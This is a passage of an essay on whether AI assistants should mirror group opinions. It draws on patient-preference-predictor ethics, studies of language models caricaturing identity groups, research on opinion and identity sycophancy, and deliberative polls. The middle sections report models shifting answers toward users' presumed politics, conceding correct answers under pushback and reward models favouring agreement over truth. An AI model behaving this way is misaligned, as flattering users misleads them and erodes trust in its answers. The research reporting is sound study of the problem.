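Medical ethicists have argued for almost twenty years about a tool that would mirror group preferences in real medical decisions. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped and who suffered a severe brain injury. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents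 disagree about what she would have wanted. In many countries, the standard for such cases is substituted judgment, under which the family should choose what the patient would choose if she could.

Annette Rid and David Wendler argued that a patient preference predictor could help. When it is unclear which treatment is medically best, families identify the one the patient would want only slightly more often than a coin toss would, according to Earp and colleagues, and many find the responsibility distressing. Treatment preferences also correlate with traits such as age, sex, religion and education. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that Rid and Wendler therefore proposed large surveys to record people's traits, values and experiences along with the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model could then estimate what a patient like S would most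 likely choose. If the aim is to give patients the treatment they would have wanted, and the model identifies it more often than families do, refusing to consult it means that more patients get treatment they would have rejected. In 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reported that a simple population-based indicator, an early version of the idea, predicted preferences as accurately as families did.

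Sharadin (2018) objected in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*. Courts are reluctant to hold someone liable on bare statistics, even when the statistics make liability probable. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 Massachusetts case, a bus had forced a driver off the road, and the company she sued was the only one licensed to run buses on that street. The court required more than mathematical probability. The prediction that S would refuse the feeding tube rests on the same sort of evidence, namely that most similar young women would refuse it. Sharadin concludes that courts' reluctance is either sound in both settings or mistaken in both, so anyone who takes it seriously in court should worry about the predictor.

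One reason to treat the hospital more leniently is that S's doctors have no neutral option. Continuing to feed her and stopping are both decisions about her life, so the doctors may have to use evidence that a court could do without. A court with inadequate evidence can find for the defendant. An assistant is closer to the court's position, because it can give a balanced answer instead of guessing.

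John (2018), in *Messy autonomy*, also found the predictor troubling, and noted that Sharadin had traced such unease to a worry about disrespect for patients' autonomy. Earp and colleagues attribute to John the strong view that decisions for a patient should use only the reasons, values and evidence that she used or would have used herself. S presumably never chose anything because most women of 26 would choose it. Another critic, Mainz, added that patients may care how others work out their wishes, and some would hate to have it done by demographic category. In *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used...* , which concerns patients with no family or friends to speak for them, Sharadin (2019) raised a practical problem that also applies to assistants. Someone has to choose which traits go into the model and how much each one counts, and several choices may be reasonable. The Pennsylvania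 Democrat may also be a Methodist, a veteran and a grandmother, and the "group view" an assistant gives her will depend on which of these it uses.

Earp and colleagues, who include both Rid and Wendler, tried to meet the objections with a personalized predictor. They would further train a language model on material such as the patient's emails, blog posts, medical records and questionnaire answers. While the older tool might show that most women like S would refuse the tube, the new one might predict from her own writing a high chance that she would want to keep it. They expect the new tool to be more accurate, especially for people who are unlike their group, and to reflect the patient's own values.

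The personalised patient preference predictor (P4) has had many critics. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to objections about technical reliability, privacy, cost and harm to family relationships. Some critics doubt that social media posts show what a person authentically values. Starke and Jox argued that respecting a patient requires grasping the reasoning behind her preferences, which comes from knowing her and her story. Earp and colleagues answer that a husband who remembers his wife saying she would never want a feeding tube can report her wish without understanding her reasons, and few people would think he had failed to respect her. That is a good answer to the objection about understanding, but the husband is reporting a wish he heard, while a model may be inferring one that nobody ever heard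 her express. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* calls for a different AI tool.

Starke and Jox have since helped build their own prototype, using somewhat different methods. Its accuracy averaged 70.6%, about equal to or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. Researchers test such tools by asking healthy people about imagined illnesses and checking whether the tool predicts their answers, because the incapacitated patients it is meant for can't say whether it was right. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients supported using such a predictor. But participants wanted to decide for themselves how to use the result, and worried about bias against minorities and about hospitals using it to deny expensive care.

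The main difference between S and the Pennsylvania Democrat is that an assistant can ask the Democrat what she thinks. Much of the case for the predictor is that nothing better is available, and even its defenders propose it only for patients who left no adequate instructions. Once the person can speak, a prediction from similar people loses most of its purpose. Like many Americans, the Democrat may say she doesn't know what she thinks about Taiwan, and her group's majority view is no substitute for an opinion she hasn't formed. An assistant filling in a survey for a user who is away is in a situation closer to S's case, but it can usually leave the question until she is back.

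Of the proposals that Earp and colleagues discuss, Ballantyne and Style's suits an assistant best. They propose having the personalized predictor draft a person's advance instructions while she is still well, so that she can correct or approve them. An assistant could likewise show a user its guess about her politics before relying on it.

### Caricature

An assistant that speaks for a group can treat its members as individuals and still wrong them. Beeghly imagines a man, raised in a closed sect, who sees a gay rights protest from a bus and thinks of the protesters as degenerates. He satisfies Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of treating people as individuals, because he has no reasonable access to better information. He also satisfies Eidelson's conditions, because he believes the protesters freely chose how to live, but he still wrongs them. A language model can similarly draw on everything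 it has absorbed about a group and produce an insulting picture of its members.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compared four models' answers with those of people who held the identities the models were told to adopt. The study covered nine varied questions, 16 demographic identities and 3,200 human participants, and found that the models could misportray groups and make their members seem more alike than they are. Training is a plausible explanation. Much of the text about a minority on the internet comes from other people, and text seldom states its author's identity, so a model has trouble separating what members say from what outsiders say about them. A model that favors the most likely continuation will also tend to leave out a group's less common views.

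Those four models are old, but newer ones also distort groups, including Pew's digital twins and the models Wang and colleagues tested. All three studies had models answer as particular people or as members of a group. An assistant that describes a group's arguments in its own voice might distort the group less.

If it doesn't, the more modest kind of mirroring has a problem too. Three of the four reasons for mirroring support representing a group's concerns at least as well as they support repeating its conclusions, but a caricature represents neither the concerns nor the conclusions. A Republican who asks for the Democratic case on Taiwan could get the case that Republicans imagine Democrats make, and would have no easy way to notice. Revel and Pénigaud's mirror criterion, that citizens should recognize themselves in a picture of public opinion, suggests that developers could check such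 answers by showing them to Democrats and asking whether they would put the case that way themselves.

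## Do assistants already fit their answers to a user's group?

Language models often shift their answers toward a user's politics when the prompt describes the user. The shift is smaller and less regular when they must infer her politics from ordinary conversation. Opinion sycophancy is a shift toward a view the user has stated, as when the Pennsylvania Democrat says she opposes defending Taiwan and the assistant then agrees with her. If she mentions only her party and the answer moves toward what Democrats tend to think, the shift is identity sycophancy, because the model infers the view from who she is.

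### How training came to reward agreement

Early tests couldn't show whether a model was responding to a user's identity or to their opinion, because the user's self-description supplied both. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write multiple-choice tests of other models. In some of them, the user began with a self-description that revealed a view on politics, philosophy or language research. Larger models were more likely to repeat the political views in the prompt, according to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of the field.

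*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all long since replaced, on more ordinary requests. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument if the user claimed to like it and more negative feedback if the user claimed to dislike it. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When users challenged an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

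Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in the ratings that developers use for training. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset that records which reply a rater preferred, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. For each feature i, φᵢ is +1 if the first reply has more of it, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they are level. They estimated a weight αᵢ for each feature so that

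P(rater prefers the first reply) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), the same function that reward models use. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also helped a reply, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

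Training can magnify a preference that small. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 56% of the time. A reward model fitted to their choices will score the agreeable reply about 0.24 points higher. A language model trained only to raise its score would give the agreeable reply every time, because even a slightly higher score is better. Developers limit how far this training can move a model, and they reward other qualities too, so the real effect is weaker.

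Claude 2's reward model sometimes scored agreement above truth. When a user stated a misconception, it scored a persuasive endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's training. When the researchers instead used the same reward model only to pick the best of up to 32 replies, some forms decreased, so the result depends on how developers use the scores.

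*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) has since found that raters' preference for agreement is less consistent than this account suggests. It measured how often raters preferred the more agreeable reply, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in the Anthropic dataset and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. Much of the preference appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether ratings teach a model to flatter people therefore depends a good deal on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to judge.

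AI raters can add their own bias because they follow written scoring guides. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write a guide for "social harmony", the guide favored replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model on guides for 20 values and, separately, on guides for the opposite values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% after training on the original values and 36.9% after training on their opposites. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 values picked at random gave mixed results.

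Ratings explain opinion sycophancy better than identity sycophancy. A rater can see that a reply agrees with what the user said, but may not know what the user's party thinks about the subject. Sharma and colleagues did count agreement with beliefs that users had only implied, but they couldn't reliably separate its effect from the effect of agreement with stated beliefs. They also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must contribute. One likely source is learning to predict text. An essay by a self-described conservative usually goes on to express conservative views, so a model that learns to continue such essays learns to connect the author's self-description with those views.

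### Separating identity from opinion

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, varied identity and opinion independently. They began with 450 policy dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, including the use of force and military spending. For each dilemma, GPT-4.1 wrote a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one, City X raised its minimum wage, after which low-wage workers earned 20% more and 12% of small businesses moved operations to neighboring areas.

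Thirteen models then gave their opinion of each news item in up to 200 words. Each model answered under four conditions: with no information about the user, with a description of the user's political group, with a first-person opinion that gave no clue to the user's identity, and with both the description and an opinion. The descriptions covered the nine groups in a Pew typology of Americans, which runs from the "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Three AI judges scored every reply from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). The shift is the average score in a condition minus the score in the no-information condition. Since the news item stayed the same, a consistent shift must come from the added information.

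When given only a description of the user's group, all 13 models shifted their answers toward the side associated with that group. To compare models, Fu and colleagues took each model's shift for right-leaning users and subtracted its shift for left-leaning users, counting rightward movement as positive and leftward as negative. They calculated the same gap for users who stated their opinions. A large positive gap means the model's answers move far toward the user's side.

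| Model | Gap from identity | Gap from stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Across the 13 models, those that followed identity most tended to follow stated opinions least, with a rank correlation of −0.76, though the exact figure is uncertain with so few models. Kimi K2.5 ranked last in following opinions because it moved against them, leaning left when the user argued for the right and vice versa. A developer who tested only for opinion sycophancy would have rated it as fairly resistant and missed its response to identity.

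Giving a model both the description and an opinion shifted its answers little more than the stronger of the two did alone. The combined shift averaged between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the two separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5 points.

When a user from the "Committed Conservatives" group voiced a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5's answers moved 6.9 points to the right and those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.8. This is the most troubling result in the study for anyone who thinks an assistant should treat people as individuals, because the models seem to have favored the group's typical views over the opinion the user gave.

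Muddled test opinions might explain this result, though. GPT-4.1 wrote the opinions in the voice of each group, and some were unclear about which side they took. One example in the paper is meant to be a right-leaning opinion on family leave from a left-wing user, but it ends by calling for paid leave to be "a right, not a favor". If the left-leaning opinions written for conservatives had the same problem, the models may have been responding to what the user said rather than to the user's group.

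The judges also recorded whether each reply was one-sided.

| Share of replies that | No information | Identity only | Opinion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat one position as the only defensible one | 18% | 30% | 38% | 49% |
| Leave out one side's facts or arguments | 9% | 20% | 28% | 39% |

When the prompt gave only the user's identity, the share of replies that left out one side's case more than doubled, but four in five still included both sides. A user would find this kind of tailoring hard to notice. The Pennsylvania Democrat might suspect flattery if she had told the assistant her view on Taiwan and it agreed, but she would have little reason to suspect it if she had mentioned only her party.

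### How far the prompt invited tailoring

The prompt's wording probably made the identity shifts larger. In the published example, the model was told that it was "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below" and was asked to give an opinion without mentioning the user's social category. A model could reasonably interpret this as a request to tailor the answer discreetly.

The descriptions also contained much more than a label. The one for Faith and Flag Conservatives included their support for Donald Trump, their restrictive views on abortion, and the share who favor military strength over diplomacy (75%). A model answering a question about military spending had therefore already been given the group's opinion and had to infer very little. A user who writes "I'm a Democrat in Pennsylvania" gives an assistant far less information, so its answers may shift much less.

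Fu and colleagues ruled out a simpler explanation, that the results depended on where the identity description and opinions were placed. The identity description was originally in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, and opinions were in the user's message. On 30 items, they moved the identity description into the user's message for one model and the opinion into the system prompt for another, and both effects remained. But they didn't test a bare party label or remove the sentence about writing for a particular user.

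The scores are rough, too. The judges ranked the models' opinions similarly when the prompt contained no information about the user, but agreed less about the shifts. They agreed least when the prompt contained both an identity and an opinion, with a correlation of only 0.38 between one pair of judges. On 100 of those replies, the judges' average scores correlated at 0.63 with human ratings, which leaves about 60% of the variation in the human ratings unexplained.

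Some scores also look too extreme. The judges gave +8.5 out of 10 to a reply that expressed concern about what air-quality rules would cost small businesses but suggested "a more balanced approach" that considered both the environment and local economies. Kimi's 6.9-point move may therefore overstate how much its answers changed. The direction of the identity shifts is more credible than their size, because it appeared in all 13 models and closely followed the order of the groups from left to right.

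### Real conversation histories

Few users give an assistant a paragraph about their political group. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead. For two weeks, 38 students from 11 American colleges asked a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions, on subjects like coursework, cooking and travel. Each student asked an average of about 90 questions.

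GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then each explained a possible US government policy on topics such as abortion, immigration and taxes, once with the student's conversation history and once without. The students saw the two explanations in random order and rated how closely each reflected their political views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar). The models also guessed each student's politics from the history. Students rated Claude's guess at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases and GPT-4.1 Mini's in 71%.

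Having the history did not by itself significantly change how well explanations matched the student's views. The average match rose by 0.18 points for Claude and fell by 0.04 for GPT-4.1 Mini, both well within chance. But explanations matched better when the model described the student's politics very accurately than when it declined to guess them, by about half a point with Claude and a quarter of a point with GPT-4.1 Mini. Neither gender nor being liberal was associated with a significant change in the match.

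The finding about demographics can be consistent with Fu and colleagues' results because the two studies measured different things. Fu and colleagues measured whether answers moved left or right, while Jain and colleagues measured whether they moved closer to the user. If a model gave liberals more liberal explanations and conservatives more conservative ones, and both groups' ratings rose by half a point, the demographic result would be zero even though the model had tailored every answer. The result shows only that the study found no group whose views the models matched more closely than others'. With 38 students, it could also have missed a modest difference.

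The lack of an average effect is better evidence against widespread tailoring, and weak cues probably explain it. Fu and colleagues gave the models a summary of the group's politics right beside the question. In Jain and colleagues' student study, the models had to find political clues among questions about statistics homework and car repairs, and often found none. When they correctly inferred a student's politics, their answers moved in the direction that Fu and colleagues would predict. But Jain and colleagues didn't randomly assign which conversations led to correct inferences. Some students may have stated political opinions in theirs, in which case part of the effect is opinion sycophancy.

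The same histories had a larger effect on personal advice. The researchers adapted ten stories from a Reddit forum where members had judged the storyteller to be in the wrong, and measured how often each model found no fault with the user. Adding a memory profile (a summary of facts about the user drawn from past conversations) raised that rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The rate did not change significantly for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user also made some models more agreeable, so not all of the increase comes from information about the user.

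### Profiles that match the user and profiles that don't

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a user's profile makes models more agreeable simply by making the conversation feel personal, in which case anyone's profile would have the same effect. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to tempt a model into agreeing with a claim made by an invented person. Each message came with no profile, with a one-paragraph profile of that person, or with the profile of someone as different as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and race. A grader then decided whether the model had endorsed the claim, or failed to challenge it, when it should have pushed back.

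The matched profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points, from about 22% to 29%. The mismatched profile raised it by 0.35 points, which could easily be chance. The matched profile raised it in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

The models therefore responded to the fit between the profile and the claim. They might challenge a false medical belief less if the profile describes someone expected to hold it. This is opinion sycophancy strengthened by knowledge of the user, since every message already contained a claim. The experiment can't show whether the models would have supplied the claim from the profile alone, as in Fu and colleagues' identity condition. It also provides little evidence about questions of value, because the grader needs some standard for when agreement is wrong.

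The profile mattered less when it was further from the question. It added 3.9 points when about 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words) of unrelated math, science and coding questions came in between. It added only 1.8 points when the text in between was a conversation of the same length by the person in the profile, perhaps because the conversation already contained much of the same information. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think their figures probably overstate the effect on real users, who reveal less about themselves than invented people with tidy profiles and messages written to match.

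### Names, dialect and choice of words

Users can also give away information without meaning to, through hints such as a name, a dialect or a turn of phrase. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes implicit personalization, in which a model infers a user's background from such hints in the prompt and changes its response accordingly.

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) examined how signs of identity in a user's writing affected answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. Race, gender and age consistently influenced the responses. Some of these questions have factual answers, so two people with the same qualifications who ask what salary to request should get the same figure, however they write.

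These inferences can also override what a user says about herself. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) separately controlled whether a conversation stated the user's demographic group and whether it contained stereotyped content. They found that stereotyped content could lead a model to assume a gender other than the one the user had stated. A Republican who asks about bicycle lanes and oat milk might likewise get answers meant for a Democrat, even after saying which party she belongs to, though nobody seems to have tested this.

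The effect of any one group label is harder to measure. A first name can suggest race, age, class and religion at once, and a dialect can suggest region as well as race, so a researcher may attribute a model's response to the wrong one. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) examines how results also differ depending on which cue researchers choose. A model that ignores "I am a Black woman" could still react to a name or a phrase, so developers need to test several cues before concluding that it treats groups alike.

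### What reduces the effect

Better scoring during training can reduce opinion sycophancy on factual questions. Sharma and colleagues had Claude 2's reward model pick the best of 4,096 replies from a model told to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% when an ideal scorer that always preferred the truth made the choice. Even just inserting a request for truthful answers into the conversation before the reward model scored it helped somewhat. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend drawing raters from a wider range of people and checking scoring guides for wording that rewards agreement.

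Developers can train a model not to fit its answers to a user's party without deciding which answer is right. On a question like whether Taiwan is worth fighting for, which has no true answer to look up, they can change the user's party, ask again, and train against any difference in the facts or the conclusion. They should vary identity and stated opinion separately, since Fu and colleagues' results suggest that a model can be swayed by one but not the other.

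Giving a model a political persona doesn't do much to stop users from swaying its answers. Fu and colleagues assigned five models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. The persona changed a model's starting position, but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's identity or opinion shifted its answers.

Holding back information about the user is more promising. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that assistants leave out the user's profile when they need to correct a factual error or have good reason to disagree. Jain and colleagues suggest detecting when a model has drifted toward the user by comparing its answers with and without the conversation history. Fu and colleagues also mention a proposal by Brian Christian and Matan Mazor called self-blinding, in which a model works out its answer without the detail that might bias it. With the Taiwan question, an assistant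 could choose its facts and arguments without seeing the user's party, then use what it knows about her only to decide what needs explaining.

Sometimes, though, the user wants her background taken into account. For these cases, Jain and colleagues propose showing the memory profile at the top of the conversation, marking which details the assistant used for each answer, and letting the user control how much it personalizes. The Pennsylvania Democrat could then see that her party had affected the answer about Taiwan, and ask for one that didn't use her party.

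## How do opinions change when people deliberate?

An assistant that ignores the Pennsylvania Democrat's party still has to work out how to help her. Much of the best evidence on how people move from a stated opinion to a considered judgment comes from deliberative polls like the one in Philadelphia.

### How a deliberative poll works

Most people have little reason to study policy closely, because one vote among millions almost never decides anything. In a group of a dozen, a person's opinion counts for more, and they may have to explain it. Deliberative polls put a sample of the public into small groups like this. Fishkin and colleagues describe the first America in One Room, which did so in Dallas in September 2019.

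1. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, recruited a random sample of registered voters from its national panel, balanced to resemble the electorate.
2. The recruits rated each policy proposal before they had seen any of the project's materials.
3. They received a booklet with the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan advisory committee had checked it.
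4. The organizers assigned people at random to groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. Trained moderators made sure that the groups covered the arguments on both sides, and gave no hint of their own views. Nobody voted or raised hands.
5. Each group agreed on questions to put to panels of opposing experts. Groups could also send questions to neutral fact-checkers.
6. Before going home, participants filled in the same questionnaire again, in confidence.
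7. A control group answered both questionnaires but got no briefing and joined no discussions. If a news event had changed everyone's mind that month, the control group's answers would have moved too.

A citizens' jury is a related method in which usually 12 to 25 people hear evidence and try to agree on recommendations. A juror may go along with the others to reach agreement, whereas someone in a deliberative poll records their opinion privately and can contradict what they argued over the weekend.

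### Dallas, 2019

In Dallas, 523 people completed the event, and the control group had 844. They rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy on a scale from 0 to 10. Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of these as extremely polarized. On each of the 26, at least 15% of Democrats started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans started at the other. In each party, most members who took a position also had to be on the same side as their party's extreme.

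The parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of the 26 more polarized proposals. On 20, the change was still statistically significant when compared with the control group, whose opinions stayed almost the same. The 20 include rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, where the gap did not narrow significantly but the average Republican switched to the Democrats' side. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less polarized proposals.

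Deliberation can bring two parties closer together without moving both toward the middle. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34%, according to the Deliberative Democracy Lab (the later journal article gives 65% as the starting figure). Democrats moved in the same direction, with opposition to the cut rising from 58% to 75%. The gap between the parties shrank from 3.75 points on the scale to 2.33 only because Republicans moved further. On economic proposals, most of the movement was among Democrats. Their support fell from 82% to 59% for a $15 federal minimum wage, and from 62% to 21% for "baby bonds", a government-funded nest egg for every newborn. Participants had raised concerns about the national debt and about setting one wage for places with very different costs.

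Even people with the strongest views moved toward the middle of the scale. Republicans who had given the refugee proposal a 10 gave it an average of 6.5 afterwards. On all 26 proposals, participants who started at the ends of the scale moved significantly more than people in the control group who also started there. The comparison is needed because people at the end of a scale can only move inward, so a few would have done so without deliberating.

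The participants also knew somewhat more by Sunday. Their average score on seven factual questions rose from 46% to 60%, while the control group's rose by one point. Democrats and Republicans also came to like each other's parties more. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35.

### Philadelphia, 2025

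The Pennsylvania event used the same method with 175 participants and 502 controls. These figures from the Deliberative Democracy Lab show that opinion moved in several directions.

| Proposal | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More visas for low-skilled workers | 25% → 50% | 41% → 69% | 9% → 29% |
| Early in-person voting | 61% → 71% | 80% → 86% | 43% → 57% |
| State grants for community land trusts, which keep housing affordable | 66% → 44% | 81% → 55% | 54% → 44% |
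| State-funded "baby bonds" | 45% → 34% | 57% → 50% | 32% → 18% |
| Grants for rural hospitals to hire staff | 85% → 85% | 89% → 97% | 83% → 72% |

Democrats and Republicans moved further apart on some issues, so Fishkin's claim that participants "consistently depolarized" on issues that cable news treats as hopeless partisan battles is too strong. He made it in Stanford CDDRL's announcement of the results, *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*. Support for visas for low-skilled workers rose in both parties, but it rose more among Democrats, and the gap grew from 32 points to 40. On rural hospitals, the gap grew from 6 points to 25 while the overall figure stayed the same, so an unchanged total can hide a good deal of movement.

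Republican support for protecting neighborhoods zoned only for single-family houses rose from 53% to 81%. Over the same weekend, Republican support for legalizing "granny units", small extra homes on existing lots, rose from 56% to 62%. At least 43% of Republicans therefore supported both by the end. The two positions are compatible, since a town can allow a cottage behind a house and still ban apartment blocks, but the first limits new housing while the second allows more.

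Other opinions hardly changed. Support for replacing the Affordable Care Act with grants to the states was 28% before and after deliberation, and support for requiring able-bodied Medicaid recipients to work or train stayed at about 59%.

The smaller shifts are less certain. The Lab's summary doesn't include the number of participants in each party, but its percentages are consistent with about 80 Democrats, 75 Republicans and 20 independents, counting people who lean toward a party as members. If those estimates are right, the Democrats' nine-point rise in support for voter photo identification is a net change of about seven people, the Republican shift on zoning is about 20 people, and each independent accounts for five percentage points. With 65 proposals on the questionnaire, about three in each party would also show a statistically significant shift at the usual 5% level by chance alone.

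The summary also does not report how the 502 controls' answers changed. Judging by Dallas, they probably changed little, and support for defending Taiwan is very unlikely to have doubled across Pennsylvania between the two surveys. But statewide opinion could have shifted by a few points, so the control group's answers matter most for interpreting small changes, such as the one on voter identification.

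### Information or discussion?

An assistant can brief the Pennsylvania Democrat on Taiwan and answer her questions, but it can't gather a dozen other Pennsylvanians to discuss the issue with her. If talking to fellow citizens is what changes people's minds, an assistant can offer only the less important part of deliberation. Fishkin and colleagues cite two experiments as evidence that people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

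One experiment took place in Tanzania, after the country discovered natural gas worth roughly fifteen times its annual economic output. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) describes how survey teams interviewed about 2,000 adults and showed 702 of them, chosen at random, a balanced half-hour video about what to do with the gas. They then invited a random 401 of the viewers to two days of small-group discussion and expert panels in Dar es Salaam. In phone interviews some weeks later, according to the Center for Global Development, 62% of the control group favored selling the gas for revenue over using it for cheap electricity, compared with 65% of those who had only seen the video and 76% of those invited to deliberate. The video alone had no significant effect in any of the five policy areas studied. Deliberation moved opinion by about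 0.3 standard deviations in three of them: selling the gas, paying cash to households and spending on social services.

But the deliberators had more information as well as more discussion. They spent two days on the subject and could question experts, and their knowledge of the gas discovery rose by over 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for people who only watched the video. The experiment shows that half an hour of video isn't enough, but not whether two days of evidence and questions would have been enough without the group discussions.

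*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports the other, more revealing experiment. In 2002, 133 people from the New Haven area of Connecticut deliberated about whether towns should share property-tax revenue from new businesses and how much service the local airport should offer. Everybody received briefing materials on both issues. Half the groups then spent Saturday morning discussing revenue sharing, while the other half discussed the airport. Everyone answered the questionnaire at midday, when the two halves had read the same materials but deliberated about different issues.

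On revenue sharing, the half that deliberated about it first moved 0.31 points, on a scale from −1 to 1, toward voluntary or state-encouraged sharing, while the other half barely moved. The other half moved about as much after deliberating about it that afternoon. On the airport, both halves had shifted by midday, and the difference between them could easily have been due to chance. Neither half changed much after that. Most of the change on the airport seems to have come before the weekend, while people were reading the briefing and talking to family and friends.

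Farrar and colleagues suggest that this was because the airport was already a familiar issue. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles about the airport's expansion in the previous year and had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. People may need more help with an issue they have never thought about. But two issues are too few to establish this, and the morning sessions included expert panels as well as group discussion. The experiment only partly supports Fishkin and colleagues, because reading changed opinions little on one issue and may have caused most of the change on the other.

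Goodin and Niemeyer, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), reached nearly the opposite conclusion after studying an Australian citizens' jury on the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland. Over four days, 12 randomly selected residents visited the road, questioned technical and community witnesses, and wrote a report (Niemeyer and Blamey, *Deliberation in the Wilderness*, 2005). The jurors ranked the policy options at the start, after the evidence, and after the formal discussion. Most of the change in their rankings came before the formal discussion began. Goodin and Niemeyer attribute this to "deliberation within", in which people weigh the arguments in their own heads and imagine what others would say.

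Twelve people is a small sample, but a later study found a similar pattern. In *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021) surveyed three Scottish juries on wind farms at four points and found that the information phase influenced opinions most in all three. They point out that jurors also question witnesses and chat with each other during this phase. The information phase also comes first, when jurors have the most left to learn, so it has more opportunity to change their opinions than later phases do.

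The two camps disagree less than they appear to, because they mean different things by information. Participants in Tanzania watched a half-hour video, while jurors in Queensland visited the road and could cross-examine a series of witnesses. Together, the studies suggest that a short briefing changes few minds, while plenty of evidence, a chance to ask questions and time to think can change many, perhaps before any formal discussion. None of the studies tested offering all of this to one person alone, as an assistant could for the Pennsylvania Democrat. That is closer to the Queensland evidence phase than to the Tanzanian video, so an assistant's prospects are better than Fishkin and colleagues' argument implies.

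It would still lack some of what other people bring. Fishkin and colleagues cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda's conclusion that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgments or have others evaluate them. A user who loses an argument with an assistant can just end the conversation. Other participants also bring personal experience. Many people in Dallas had relatives or acquaintances who were in the country illegally, and their experiences became part of the discussion. An assistant can describe such a case, but not from personal experience.

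How much this matters depends on why people change their minds, which Farrar and colleagues leave open. Participants might connect their opinions better to values they already hold. For example, someone who cares about democracy abroad might realize that this value bears on Taiwan. An assistant could probably help with that by asking good questions. Participants might instead weigh their values differently, perhaps by thinking more about the public interest and less about their own. Meeting the people affected seems more likely to matter for that kind of change.

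### Who turns up, and what they read

In New Haven, only 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed attended the weekend discussion of tax revenue. They were somewhat better educated than those who stayed away and more likely to live in the city itself, but similar in income, gender and race. They may also have been unusually willing to change their minds. If so, the results are weaker evidence of how other people's opinions would change.

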